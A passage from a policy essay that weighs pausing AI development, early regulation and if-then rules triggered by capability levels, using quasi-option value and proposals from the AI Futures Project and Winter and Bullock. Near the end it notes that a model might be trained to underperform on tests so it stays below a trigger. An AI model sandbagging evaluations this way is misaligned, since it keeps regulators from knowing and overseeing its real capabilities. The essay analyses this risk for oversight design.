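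The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why this can be worth a sacrifice. They considered land that could be developed or left wild. Development is irreversible, but land left wild can still be developed later. Someone who compares only the average costs and benefits will develop too soon, because the comparison leaves out the chance to learn more before choosing.

Suppose a company can release an AI system that nobody could ever withdraw. The system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 10, and a 10 percent chance of bringing a loss of 80. Releasing it now is worth 9 − 8 = 1 on average, so the company should go ahead. But suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the system is safe and would cut the gain to 9. The company would then release only a safe system, and the average outcome would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the company learned nothing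 during the year, waiting would be worth only 8.1 − 8 = 0.1, less than releasing at once. The difference between 8.1 and 0.1 is the value of being able to act on what one learns, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

So a pause is worth most when people use it to find something out and nobody else takes the irreversible step in the meantime. If a rival were certain to release the same system during the year, the loss of 80 would come anyway in the unsafe case, and waiting would again be worth only 0.1. If the chance were even, waiting would be worth 4.1. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. By that estimate, American voters acting alone could get a pause of about a year, and a longer one would need an agreement with China.

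Winter and Bullock take a similar view of uncertainty but draw a milder conclusion. They would avoid strict rules for now and have the government build the ability to regulate by gathering information on advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and testing systems. They would spend almost unlimited public money on this because the possible benefit is so large. The Biden administration proposed a rule to gather such information, which would have required companies building the most advanced systems to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The rule never took effect because President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

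Their approach suits a danger that is a decade or more away. If an automated coder arrives in 2027, a government that has spent the time until then hiring experts may understand the problem better but still have no rule to deal with it.

### Rules that come too early and stay

Rules can also come too early. Winter and Bullock point to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping just before personal computers made most of the law obsolete. They also cite the argument that heavy regulation of nuclear power caused many deaths by keeping air pollution higher than it had to be. They add that a regulatory regime tends to be hard to change once a government has committed to it.

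In the thermostatic model, public demand that builds up during a long delay could overshoot and produce a law that addresses old fears. The veto points that delayed the law would then delay its repair. The campaign against data centres is a small example. The Cato Institute notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has taken the success of local restrictions as a reason to call for a national ban, and that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia. A national ban might therefore move some construction abroad, where American voters have no say over it.

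Regulating AI too much is usually a less serious mistake than regulating it too little, because a later Congress can repeal a bad rule but could not reverse a loss of control. This is only a presumption, since overregulation could also do irreversible harm if people die without a medicine or a safer power source that AI would have helped develop. So far, though, the record does not support the worry that early AI rules will last too long. President Biden's order lasted about 15 months, the order to Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the European Union postponed its main duties on high-risk systems before they took effect.

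### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can avoid choosing between acting too early and too late by passing a rule now that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level. Winter and Bullock call such rules if-then commitments. Voters and legislators decide while the danger is still uncertain, and the rule costs companies little if the danger never arrives. Once AI reaches the level, nobody needs to persuade a majority or pass a bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new law takes three years and W is 18 months. A rule passed in advance would leave a year to spare if it took three months to confirm that AI had reached the level and another three to enforce the rule.

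The AI Futures Project describes several measures that such a trigger could set off. Companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, leaving little for making models more capable. Or they might be allowed to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The project would start slowing development aggressively at about the automated coder milestone, but it warns against simply waiting for that point, because the government may change its mind, or people may agree that AI has reached the milestone only after it has reached a more dangerous one.

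If a legislature sets the level in a statute, the number may soon be obsolete. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could update the number faster, but voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly, for example to a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies operated at that limit for 18 months, the total chance of a catastrophe would be about 42 percent. A poll majority for "safety standards" is not evidence that voters would accept such a number, and a legislator would have to ask them in plainer terms.

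A trigger based on METR's task lengths would be unreliable above 16 hours. A company might also train its model to do badly on the test to keep it below the trigger, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors with inside access could probably detect this. Evaluators also need the power to act on what they find. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework under which a government body would have to test each advanced model before release but could not block the release. A company could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline, so an understaffed agency would in practice let models be released before it finished testing them. The institute adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

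Finally, the rule has to survive until AI reaches the trigger. Companies will have the strongest reason to lobby for repeal just before the limit takes effect, when they have the most to lose. By then, voters may have stopped asking for action because they believe the law has settled the matter. If the trigger rests on a presidential order, the next president can remove it in a day. A statute is much safer, because the House, the Senate and the president would normally all have to agree to repeal it. The veto points that delay action in the pessimistic argument would then protect a decision voters had already made, although the statute would have to get past them first.
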